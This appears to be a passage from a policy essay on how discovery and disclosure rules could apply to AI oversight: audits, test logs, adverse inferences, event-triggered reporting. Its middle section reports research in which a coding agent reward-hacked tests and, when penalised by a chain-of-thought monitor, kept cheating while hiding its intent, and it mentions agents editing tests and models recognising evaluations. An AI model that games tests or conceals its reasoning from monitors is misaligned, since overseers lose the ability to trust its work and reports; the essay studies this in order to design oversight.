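This is much weaker evidence about how much testing goes on. The 30 earlier trials cover about three decades and the 25 later ones only about twelve years, so there is no sign that registration reduced testing. But a public agency with no product to protect paid for these trials.

Weak enforcement makes the effect on companies harder to judge. Nicholas DeVito and colleagues (2020) checked 4,209 trials whose sponsors were required by US law to publish results within a year of the trial finishing. Sponsors published on time for only 41% of the trials, and had published at all for 64%. A sponsor that can publish late without being fined has little reason to avoid running a trial, so a strictly enforced duty could still reduce drug testing even though the current one has caused no obvious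 collapse.

### Privileges for companies that examine themselves

Companies have long told courts that they will stop examining their own safety if their opponents can read the results. In *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970), a federal court in Washington accepted a version of this argument and protected the minutes of staff meetings that reviewed a patient's death. Other courts have been unconvinced. In *Dowling v. American Hawaiian Cruises* (1992), a federal appeals court refused to recognise a privilege for routine safety reviews when an injured seaman sought the minutes of his ship's safety committee. It reasoned that companies hold such reviews anyway, to avoid accidents and lawsuits, and rarely expect them to stay confidential.

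Congress gave hospitals firmer protection in 2005. The reports a hospital sends to a specialist patient-safety organisation about its mistakes are now privileged, but the patient's original medical records are not. For the developer with twelve hacking tests, a similar law would protect the engineers' frank discussion of the score of 66 but not the score itself. Engineers would then have much less reason to avoid writing things down, although a developer who feared a bad score could still avoid running the test.

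Starting in 1993, about half of the US states passed laws that protected companies' environmental audits by keeping them confidential or reducing penalties. The federal Environmental Protection Agency opposed confidentiality. Since 1995 it has instead offered lower penalties to companies that find their own violations, report them promptly and fix them. Violations found through monitoring that the law already requires don't qualify.

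Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico (2004) compared the violations that companies reported under this policy with those the agency found itself. The self-reported violations were mostly minor. Lower penalties may lead companies to report small problems but still hide large ones, because they have more to lose by admitting a serious violation. The comparison can't show how many audits companies ran, or how many problems they fixed without telling anyone.

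*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes a workshop where AI researchers made a similar proposal. They suggested safe harbours, which protect a company from some legal consequences if it reports a risk, so that regulators hear about risks early enough to act. The environmental record suggests that this protection should depend on how serious the reported findings are, since developers could otherwise earn it by reporting trivial ones.

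### If the tests are compulsory

Governments could make the tests compulsory as well. In the example with 100 models, this stops every dangerous model, but also 20 safe ones. Polinsky and Shavell accept that if governments could perfectly regulate what companies investigate, a duty to disclose wouldn't reduce testing. They doubt that regulators know enough to do this. For example, US rules require bicycle makers to test their brakes with a rider of 150 pounds, but not with a heavier one, and don't require a test of how long the brake cables last. Mattress makers must expose a mattress to a flame and observe it for 30 minutes, but needn't test for longer or check whether the smoke is poisonous.

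AI regulators would face a worse version of this problem because models acquire new abilities faster than anyone can write rules about them. A rule might require a hacking test without specifying how many attempts the model gets, which tools it can use or how long it can run. A developer who wanted a low score could then comply by running a weak version of the test. Dranove and Jin describe a similar problem in hospitals, where publishing death rates can encourage staff to turn away the sickest patients. They also warn that companies may neglect any aspect of quality they don't have to report.

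*Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) finds that when sellers choose the test, simple pass-or-fail certificates are likely to dominate the market, and that a social planner could improve matters by raising the standard for certification. For AI, this means a regulator should set how hard a required test is, as well as what it covers.

Higher penalties for hiding results are not a complete answer. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* models a seller who must compensate buyers if caught withholding an estimate of an asset's value. When the damages or the chance of being caught increases, the seller discloses less often. The likely reason is that buyers pay more for an asset sold without disclosure if they might collect damages later. A fine paid to the state wouldn't have that effect, but the seller could still avoid disclosure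 by never acquiring the information, an option the paper also considers.

Legal liability for harm can give companies a reason to find out about risks. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its product causes, however careful it was. Polinsky and Shavell show that, in their model, a duty to disclose makes no difference under this rule. Consumers know they will be fully compensated, so information about risk doesn't affect what they buy, and the company sets its prices according to the risks it knows about. Under negligence, where a careful company pays nothing, a duty to disclose can still discourage testing. But strict liability is a poor remedy for a catastrophe, because a bankrupt developer can't compensate everyone and people who were killed can't be compensated at all.

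Required tests therefore work best for dangers that regulators already know how to test for. Developers will keep running many other tests anyway, because they can't improve or sell a model without measuring it. They are most likely to drop tests for rare and embarrassing failures that no customer has asked about. A regulator could check for these failures through random inspections, or pay an outside evaluator who has no sales to lose.

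### Training a model against its monitor

A developer avoids tests because it expects bad consequences, but a model can learn to conceal its misbehaviour without planning to, since training strengthens whatever behaviour has earned a reward. The risk is easiest to see in the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they act. This too is discarded material, because users normally see only the answer or a summary.

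In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Bowen Baker, Joost Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained a coding agent by reinforcement learning on tasks where its code had to pass automatic tests. The agent found ways to cheat, such as making the program exit with a success signal before the tests could run. A second model, GPT-4o, monitored the agent. It caught 60% of the cheating when it saw only the agent's actions and answers, and 95% when it could also read the reasoning, where the agent often stated its plan openly.

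The researchers then penalised the agent during training whenever the monitor objected to its reasoning. With a little of this training, the agent cheated less and did better at the real task. With more, it still cheated at a significant rate but stopped revealing its intentions in its reasoning, so the monitor missed much of the cheating.

Suppose a model cheats in 100 attempts, its reasoning mentions the cheating in 95, and the monitor penalises those 95. The other five still get the full reward for passing the tests. Training then makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in those five, including leaving the cheating out of its reasoning. If honest solutions earned the reward just as often, the model could learn to be honest instead. On a hard task they rarely do, so concealed cheating is often the easiest way to a high score.

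Baker and colleagues recommend that developers avoid putting strong optimization pressure on a model's reasoning, even though this means giving up an apparently easy way to improve its behaviour. They call this sacrifice a monitorability tax.

Later work shows that leaving the reasoning out of the reward doesn't always prevent concealment. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) trained models in three environments. In two of them, one based on mathematics problems and the other on a formal proof language, the reasoning became misleading and the monitor's accuracy fell sharply even when the reward depended only on the task. Adding the monitor's verdict to the reward made the concealment worse in all three environments. It slowed the spread of cheating but didn't stop it.

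The same paper tested a different reward, based on how much the reasoning reveals about the final output beyond what the request already reveals. Models trained with it kept their reasoning readable. They unlearned cheating in one environment, never began in another, and in the third cheated much less than under the other rewards. This seems to be because the reward favours informative reasoning, whereas models can avoid a monitor's penalty by leaving information out. OpenAI uses a related idea when it trains models to confess and rewards the confessions for honesty.

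Developers also cannot count on ordinary training to make reasoning easier to monitor. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found that such gains depend heavily on the training data and do not generally result from making a model more capable.

### Reading the discards without training on them

Looking at discarded material doesn't change a model. A safety team could read all 70,000 rejected payroll patches, with the reasoning behind them, and the agent would behave as before. The danger arises if the developer later uses the team's findings to train the model. An overseer can therefore demand access to reasoning and failed attempts while the developer keeps the overseer's verdicts out of training.

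In practice, it is hard to keep training rewards from affecting a model's reasoning. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists several ways reasoning can become less informative. A developer may accidentally let the grading program see the reasoning, or the reward may measure the wrong thing. Even if the developer grades only the final output, the same model writes the reasoning, so a habit learned in one can spread to the other. For example, a model penalised for mentioning a shortcut in its answer may stop mentioning it in its reasoning too.

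Rejection sampling can also teach a model to hide cheating, even when the monitor isn't part of any reward. If a developer discards every attempt that the monitor flags and trains the model on the rest, the model learns only from attempts that got past the monitor, including any cheating it missed. A developer could easily do this by accident while cleaning up training data.

Choosing between finished versions has a similar but much weaker effect. Suppose 1% of versions hide their misbehaviour. A developer that trains ten versions and releases the one with the cleanest logs has at most about a 10% chance of releasing one that hides its misbehaviour. Reinforcement learning is more dangerous because it repeats the selection thousands of times in a single training run.

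A developer also has to act on what overseers find, since the point of finding misbehaviour is to stop it. Removing the opportunity to misbehave is usually safer than penalising the model for reasoning that reveals its plan. If the payroll agent's reasoning shows that it plans to edit the tests, the developer can make the test files read-only and reward only patches that pass the original tests. The agent then gains nothing by hiding the plan. If the developer does have to penalise an action, it can rely on records that the model doesn't write, such as the list of changed files, which stay the same whatever the model leaves out of its reasoning.

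Developers can also keep some monitors out of training. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) trains models using rewards from one fixed monitor of their reasoning and evaluates them with three others. If a model has only learned to satisfy the first monitor, the others may detect this. They may also miss the same things as the first, especially if all four are similar language models, so developers would be wise to have people read a random sample as well.

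An outside evaluator makes the separation easier because it doesn't train the model. But if it returns every transcript that alarmed it, the developer may be tempted to train against them. The evaluator could instead describe the kind of misbehaviour and hold back some examples for a later check. This would slow the developer's repairs, so it would be a poor choice if the model was already in use and doing damage.

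### Private data, rivals and dangerous answers

The risk to users' privacy depends on where the discards come from. Safety tests normally use invented tasks, so disclosing their results should reveal little about anyone. The discards from everyday use are full of personal details. All eight payroll patches might come with logs of the same employees' bank accounts, and showing an overseer the seven discarded ones would create more copies that someone could leak. Removing names helps, but heavy redaction can make the records useless, as the dispute over 20 million ChatGPT conversations showed. A duty to disclose tests in full, but only a count and a small sample of the discards from everyday use, would avoid most of this problem.

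Commercial secrecy is harder to deal with, because a warning can reveal commercially useful information. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models a laboratory that has found proof of a dangerous capability. A public warning lets others prepare defences, but a rival may also take it as a sign of the laboratory's progress and invest sooner. In the model, advanced laboratories withhold reports more often because they have the most to lose from this. In one version, paying laboratories to report produces more warnings but also makes each warning more likely to speed up the rival. Adding a narrower confidential channel can greatly reduce that reaction. The model is theoretical and doesn't measure how laboratories behave, but it supports sending sensitive findings to an evaluator or regulator before the public.

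Confidential channels also have drawbacks. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) compares several ways of publishing an evaluator's findings. Publishing nothing protects proprietary information and may make developers more willing to take part, but outsiders can't judge the review and the developer faces no public pressure to fix anything. Announcing only that a review took place helps outsiders little more. A better compromise gives the developer a limited time to correct errors and request redactions, while the evaluator keeps control of the report. People can still dispute whether the redactions are fair, as they did over METR's assessment of Anthropic.

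Security is the strongest reason to restrict access to some discards. When a filter blocks a model's instructions for making a weapon, those instructions end up among the rejected answers, which may therefore be far more dangerous than anything the developer releases. Giving every regulator and evaluator a full copy would create more places to steal them from. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* reports support for tiered disclosure, in which general findings circulate widely and only trusted technical bodies see the details. For weapon instructions, the public could learn how often the model produced them and whether the filter caught them, while a cleared evaluator checked the text on the developer's own computers.

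## Which rules of discovery carry over to AI oversight?

An evaluator who reads a blocked answer on the developer's own computers does much the same job as a judge who reads a privileged document in private. But a lawsuit has advantages that AI oversight often lacks: an opponent who wants to find hidden evidence, a single decision at the end, a neutral referee and parties who fear penalties. These conditions hold to different degrees for developers and agents, so a rule of discovery may work for one and fail for the other.

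### Who wants to find the missing result?

If a model damages a customer's network, the customer will pay lawyers to search for the hidden score of 66, because finding it could win the lawsuit. A regulator gains much less by finding it and may have many other developers to watch. An outside evaluator wants to find problems but usually needs the developer to invite it back. Competitors would search harder than anyone, so no developer will give them access.

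The developer's own employees know best where to look. California's *SB 53* (2025) forbids developers from retaliating against certain employees who tell the authorities about a serious danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the act. An employee who reports a single embarrassing test score may well not be protected.

A programmer with a working payroll patch has little reason to look for the failed ones. But unlike a court, the programmer can create an opponent by having a second model read the log solely to find what the agent left out of its report. Running the second model costs little, although it may miss the same things as the agent if the two are similar.

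### When a determined opponent still can't see the evidence

Even litigants with money and a strong motive often fail to obtain evidence about AI systems. Cen, Ismael and Zheng, in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, describe a "Catch-22" in which a party must show why it needs to inspect a system, but can't show this without inspecting it. Control over the proof then passes from the court to the company that owns the system.

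Courts ruled differently in two cases about TrueAllele, a program that analyses DNA evidence. In 2015 a California appeals court refused to let a defendant named Chubbs see the program's source code, partly because patents and published articles already explained its method. In 2021 a New Jersey appeals court granted access in *State v. Pickett*. The defence in that case could cite a code audit of a similar program, FST, which had found that FST left out some of the genetic data. The omission could make a defendant look guiltier, and nobody could have learned of it from the documentation. The New Jersey court also noted that TrueAllele's developer had written six of the seven studies offered as proof that the program worked. An overseer of a new AI model will rarely be able to cite an audit of a similar model.

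A company can also argue that its software is irrelevant because a person made the decision. In *Mehrara v. Canada* (2024), a visa applicant wanted records from a program that displayed applicants' details to immigration officers. The court treated the program as a tool for organising information and found the officer's working notes irrelevant. Officials had been deleting the program's spreadsheets every day. A company could make the same argument about an agent whose work an employee approves, even if the employee sees only what the agent selected for its report.

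Access also does little for a party that lacks the means to use it. Cen and colleagues list seven things that developers have and their opponents usually lack: models, data, documentation, logs, expertise, computing power and infrastructure. The New York Times said its side spent more than 150 hours searching OpenAI's training data before losing the results. The news publishers then asked OpenAI to admit which articles it had used, and OpenAI complained that this amounted to nearly 500 million separate requests.

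Cen and colleagues propose a three-part test for courts:

1. The judge asks whether the party seeking access could prove its claim with the developer's level of access but not with its own. If not, the request fails.
2. The judge divides the benefit of the requested access by its risk, and does the same for the least access that would reproduce the basis of the complaint. The request passes if its ratio is at least as high. The benefit is what the party would have to spend to get equivalent access by itself, and the risk is the developer's expected financial loss.
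3. The developer can offer another form of access that would prove as much. It can even accept an adverse inference instead.

Suppose the customer with the damaged network wants every run log. Recreating the logs would cost $2 million, and releasing them would put $100,000 of the developer's money at risk, a ratio of 20. The least access needed to reproduce the complaint would cost $300,000 to recreate and put $20,000 at risk, a ratio of 15. The request passes, and the developer might then offer supervised tests of the model instead.

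The calculation looks more exact than it is. A log can be expensive to recreate and still have no value as evidence, and the developer would supply most of the figures for its own risk. The first step also repeats the Catch-22, because the judge has to guess what the hidden evidence would prove. The third step is more useful for oversight. A regulator that can't have the model itself may learn as much from good documentation and enough computing time to run its own tests.

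### One verdict or many decisions?

A court asks whether a piece of evidence could have changed the verdict, but a developer repeatedly decides whether to train a model further, let employees use it, release it, update it or give it new tools. The score of 66 might not matter while the model has no internet access, but matter a great deal once it does.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that changes to a system can make an audit's conclusion misleading within days or weeks. They want certificates that lapse when the conditions behind them change. Financial auditors have thresholds for materiality, but Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has agreed how large a change in a model's abilities should count as material.

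The programmer's decision to accept a patch is closer to a verdict. A failed attempt that deleted a shared file may be irrelevant to whether the final patch works, but it matters when the programmer later decides whether to give the same agent access to the bank files. The software should therefore keep every attempt, even if it shows the programmer only those relevant to the current patch.

### Judges and penalties

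Brundage and colleagues would send disputes over access to an independent mediator, so that a developer can't stall an audit by arguing. That would be fairer than OpenAI's pilot with Transluce, where the last appeal goes to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. But a mediator without legal powers can't order a developer to hand over files. A regulator that can delay a release has more leverage, since a delay may cost a large developer far more than a fine.

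Overseeing agents requires a judge much less, because the company that runs an agent normally controls its log and can open it without asking anyone. Punishment is harder, because an agent has no money or licence to lose. The company can restrict the agent, for example by revoking its permission to send email, which protects the company whether or not the agent behaves better. It can also replay the agent to see whether the problem recurs, or retrain it at the risk of teaching it to conceal the behaviour. Any threat of punishment has to target the people who build the software and decide what it records.

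### Seven rules compared

| Rule | For a developer | For an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Materiality | Transfers with changes: fixed triggers replace the developer's prediction | Fails if the agent is the judge; the software can apply triggers |
| Preservation | Transfers with changes: the duty starts with the test, not the dispute | Transfers with changes: the software keeps the log |
| Certification | Transfers | Fails: a person has to sign |
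| Lists of withheld items | Transfers | Transfers with changes: the software writes the list |
| Private inspection | Transfers with changes: an auditor replaces the judge | Seldom needed |
| Adverse inference | Transfers with changes: no proof of intent | Transfers with changes: the run doesn't count |
| Protected drafts | Transfers with changes: covers discussion, not results | Fails |

### Material to an investor

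Under US securities law, public companies already have to decide which facts are material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider them important. For uncertain events, courts weigh the probability against the size of the effect. Since 2023, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share markets, has required public companies to report material cyberattacks within four business days on a form called the 8-K. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes using the materiality standard for AI too, with a similar 8-K entry for AI incidents, such as a model that misprices loans, and a section on AI risks in each company's annual report.

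They also examined 7,856 AI-related 8-K filings by 1,741 companies between November 2022 and September 2025. About two thirds were positive in tone, and few mentioned safety or guardrails. Companies use this form largely to announce contracts and financial results, so some of that optimism is to be expected. The researchers used a small language model to classify the tone and didn't compare these filings with ones on other subjects. The finding is still a reason to be wary of letting companies decide which news about AI is important. More than half of the 500 largest US companies did list AI as a risk in their 2024 annual reports, but often in generic terms.

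A larger problem is that the public has more to lose than investors do. Suppose a failed test indicates a 1-in-1,000 chance of a disaster that would bankrupt a developer worth $500 billion and cause $5 trillion of damage. The shareholders' expected loss is $500 million, or 0.1% of the company's value, which many investors would ignore. The expected damage is ten times as large, and most of it would fall on other people.

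The standard also doesn't cover every developer. In 2025 neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was a public company, and Strauss and colleagues wanted Congress to reverse changes from 2012 that let large companies stay private longer. Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026, as Fortune reported that month in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...*, so at least its investors should soon see more.

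### Reports that an event sets off

Drug makers, airlines and carmakers have to report certain events whether or not they think investors would care. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, propose a similar system for AI and contrast it with SEC filings, in which companies assess their own risks. They compared 11 existing reporting systems and recommend requiring developers to report a short list of severe events and letting them report others voluntarily. They also suggest protecting those who report promptly and honestly. Pilots who report safety problems to NASA, for example, get some protection against losing their licences.

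This fits discarded material better than the investor test does. If the trigger were "any run that scores 50 or more", the developer would have to report the 66 regardless of the average, and nobody would have to predict the regulator's decision. Software could send the report even if no employee had opened the file of scores. For an agent, the triggers might be changing a test file, deleting something outside the task or sending data to an address the user never mentioned.

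Gailmard and colleagues designed their system for harm and near misses after release, so a regulator would have to extend it to tests. They also point out that a count of bad events means little without knowing how often people used the AI system. The music publishers' dispute with Anthropic centered on the same missing information, so each report would need to state the number of runs. A short list of triggers will also miss dangers that nobody has thought of, so overseers would still need a random sample of everything else.

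### Keeping, signing and listing

In litigation, the duty to preserve evidence begins when a party should expect a lawsuit. That is too late for AI, because by the time a model does damage, a routine clean-up may have deleted the tests that would explain it. The duty should begin when a test starts and last at least as long as anyone uses the model. If the model runs as an agent, the software running it should save the log where the agent can't delete it. Everyday conversations need a shorter retention period because they contain details of other people's private lives.

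Certification transfers easily to developers. A named executive could sign a statement that the list of runs is complete as far as they know after a reasonable inquiry. The inquiry is the valuable part, because an executive who had never asked for the twelve scores couldn't honestly sign. SB 53 bans misleading statements, but its good-faith exception gives some protection to a company that didn't look. Brundage and colleagues cite evidence that financial audits improved when the lead auditor had to sign them.

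An agent's signature would provide very little assurance, because it is another output from the model whose honesty is in doubt. OpenAI's trained confessions are the nearest equivalent. They can point an overseer to a problem, but they can't make the agent answerable for a false confession. The company that runs the agent should sign instead, after its software has checked that every run has a log.

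A list of withheld items carries over to both. California requires descriptions of redactions, but these leave out any failed test that was never in the published document. A better list would have a line for every test, giving its date, purpose, number of runs and the reason for withholding any results. For the payroll patch, the software could show the programmer that, of eight runs, three failed the tests and one tried to edit them. This takes a few seconds to read and gives the programmer a reason to open that last run's log.

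### Inspecting a company that may be lying

A judge reads disputed documents in private because the other side shouldn't see them. An auditor can read a developer's secrets the same way, but must consider that the developer may have prepared what it shows for the audit. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discuss this "Volkswagen problem" in a Lawfare interview. The name refers to the carmaker whose software recognised emissions tests and ran the engine more cleanly during them.

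Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of audit, with rough cost estimates that they call highly uncertain.

| Level | Length and cost | What it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Glaring gaps, but no deliberate concealment |
| 2 | Months; $1 million or more | Carelessness and cherry-picked test results |
| 3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | Most concealment |
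| 4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including selective disclosure |

At the second level, auditors repeat a sample of the developer's own tests, which can expose a misleading result even if the original file stays hidden. If the model crosses the danger threshold on one run in twelve, an auditor who runs the hacking test twelve more times has a 65% chance of seeing this, and 36 runs raise the chance to 96%. But auditors still assume that the areas they sample are typical and that the developer isn't actively deceiving them, so they could miss a whole series of tests that the developer never mentioned.

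Finding such a series reliably requires the fourth level, with tamper-evident logs, unannounced inspections, several independent teams and rewards for employees who reveal hidden computing. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues considered this infeasible and guessed that it might be ready by late 2027 if serious investment began soon. They recommended the first level for advanced AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Brundage runs an institute that promotes these audits, and several co-authors work for organisations that could carry them out, so they have an interest in demand for audits. That makes it more believable when they admit that the achievable levels can't rule out deception.

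A developer could also shop for auditors, as litigants shop for experts. Standard contracts, which Brundage and colleagues recommend, would make this harder. It would help, too, to require a developer that publishes one audit to disclose every other audit it commissioned on the same question. The English court used the same reasoning when it made Edwards-Tubb choose between disclosing his first expert's report and giving up his second.

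Private inspection is rarely necessary for an agent, because the company that runs it can read the log. The exception is reasoning that the model's supplier hides from customers, which an auditor could read on their behalf.

### A missing log counts as a failed test

Suppose a regulator requires 100 runs of the password test and allows at most two failures. The developer supplies 97 logs, all passes, and says it lost the other three. The model passes if the regulator ignores the missing runs, but not if the regulator draws an adverse inference and counts all three as failures.

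Unlike an American judge dealing with lost electronic data, a regulator shouldn't need proof of intent, because it isn't punishing anyone. The rule also removes most of the reward for deleting a bad result, even if no one can prove the deletion was deliberate.

In a test with scores, a missing run should count as the worst possible result, not merely as a failure. Otherwise a developer would still gain by deleting a disastrous run. If the log of the run that scored 66 disappeared, the regulator would enter a score of 100 instead. But this would raise the average of the twelve runs only to 36, so a regulator who looked only at the average would still approve the model.

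Honest developers also lose logs, and a crash shouldn't keep a good model off the market. The regulator could allow only one repeat run, with an auditor watching. An unsafe model that passes 5% of the time has a 9.75% chance of passing at least one of two runs, so even one repeat nearly doubles its chance of passing. A developer who keeps losing logs should have to start the series again.

Financial auditors respond more mildly when a company denies them enough evidence. They normally qualify their opinion or decline to give one, rather than declare the accounts false. Brundage and colleagues cite these auditing standards in support of adverse inferences against developers who refuse access without a good reason. The difference between withholding an opinion and drawing an adverse inference hardly matters for an approval decision, because a model whose auditor gives no opinion on its safety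 hasn't been shown to be safe. But it matters a great deal in a lawsuit, where the inference could decide who pays.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) goes further than the auditors do. It covers defective products, including software, put on the market after December 8, 2026. An injured person who presents a plausible claim can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer fails to do so, the court presumes that the product was defective, whether or not the failure was intentional, though the manufacturer can try to rebut that presumption. The court can also require the evidence to be presented in a form that is easy to understand, which would discourage document dumps.

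The directive's disclosure duty covers evidence "at the defendant's disposal", so a developer that deleted its logs years earlier might argue that it had nothing to disclose. The directive also compensates only individuals, and not for property used exclusively for work, so the company with the damaged network couldn't rely on it.

The inference is easier to apply to an agent, and nobody needs to feel accused. If the log of one payroll run is missing, the software discards that patch and runs the agent again. The rule also helps when an overseer samples the rejected patches. If the overseer picks 300 and finds nothing harmful, but six have no log, up to 2% of the sample could be harmful, and the overseer shouldn't claim that none of it is. The developer should be slow to penalise the model for missing logs in training, because the fault usually lies in the software, and the model might learn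 to produce logs that only look complete.

### Does an agent need private drafts?

The reason for protecting lawyers' work product applies to engineers too, so a developer has a fair claim to keep its engineers' discussion of the 66 private, as long as it hands over the score and the run log.

An agent has no career to protect, and it won't try fewer patches out of embarrassment because a programmer can read the failed ones. Its closest equivalent to candour is openness in its written reasoning, which can suffer if a developer penalises what the reasoning reveals. Lawyers' drafts need protection from readers, but hiding an agent's reasoning from overseers wouldn't prevent this problem, because the reasoning needs protection from the training process.

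People who use agents may still need privacy. When a lawyer has an agent prepare a case, its discarded drafts can reveal the lawyer's strategy, so the usual protection for a lawyer's case preparation should cover them. The firm's staff could read the drafts to check the agent, but the opponent couldn't, and an outside evaluator would need the client's consent or a redacted copy.
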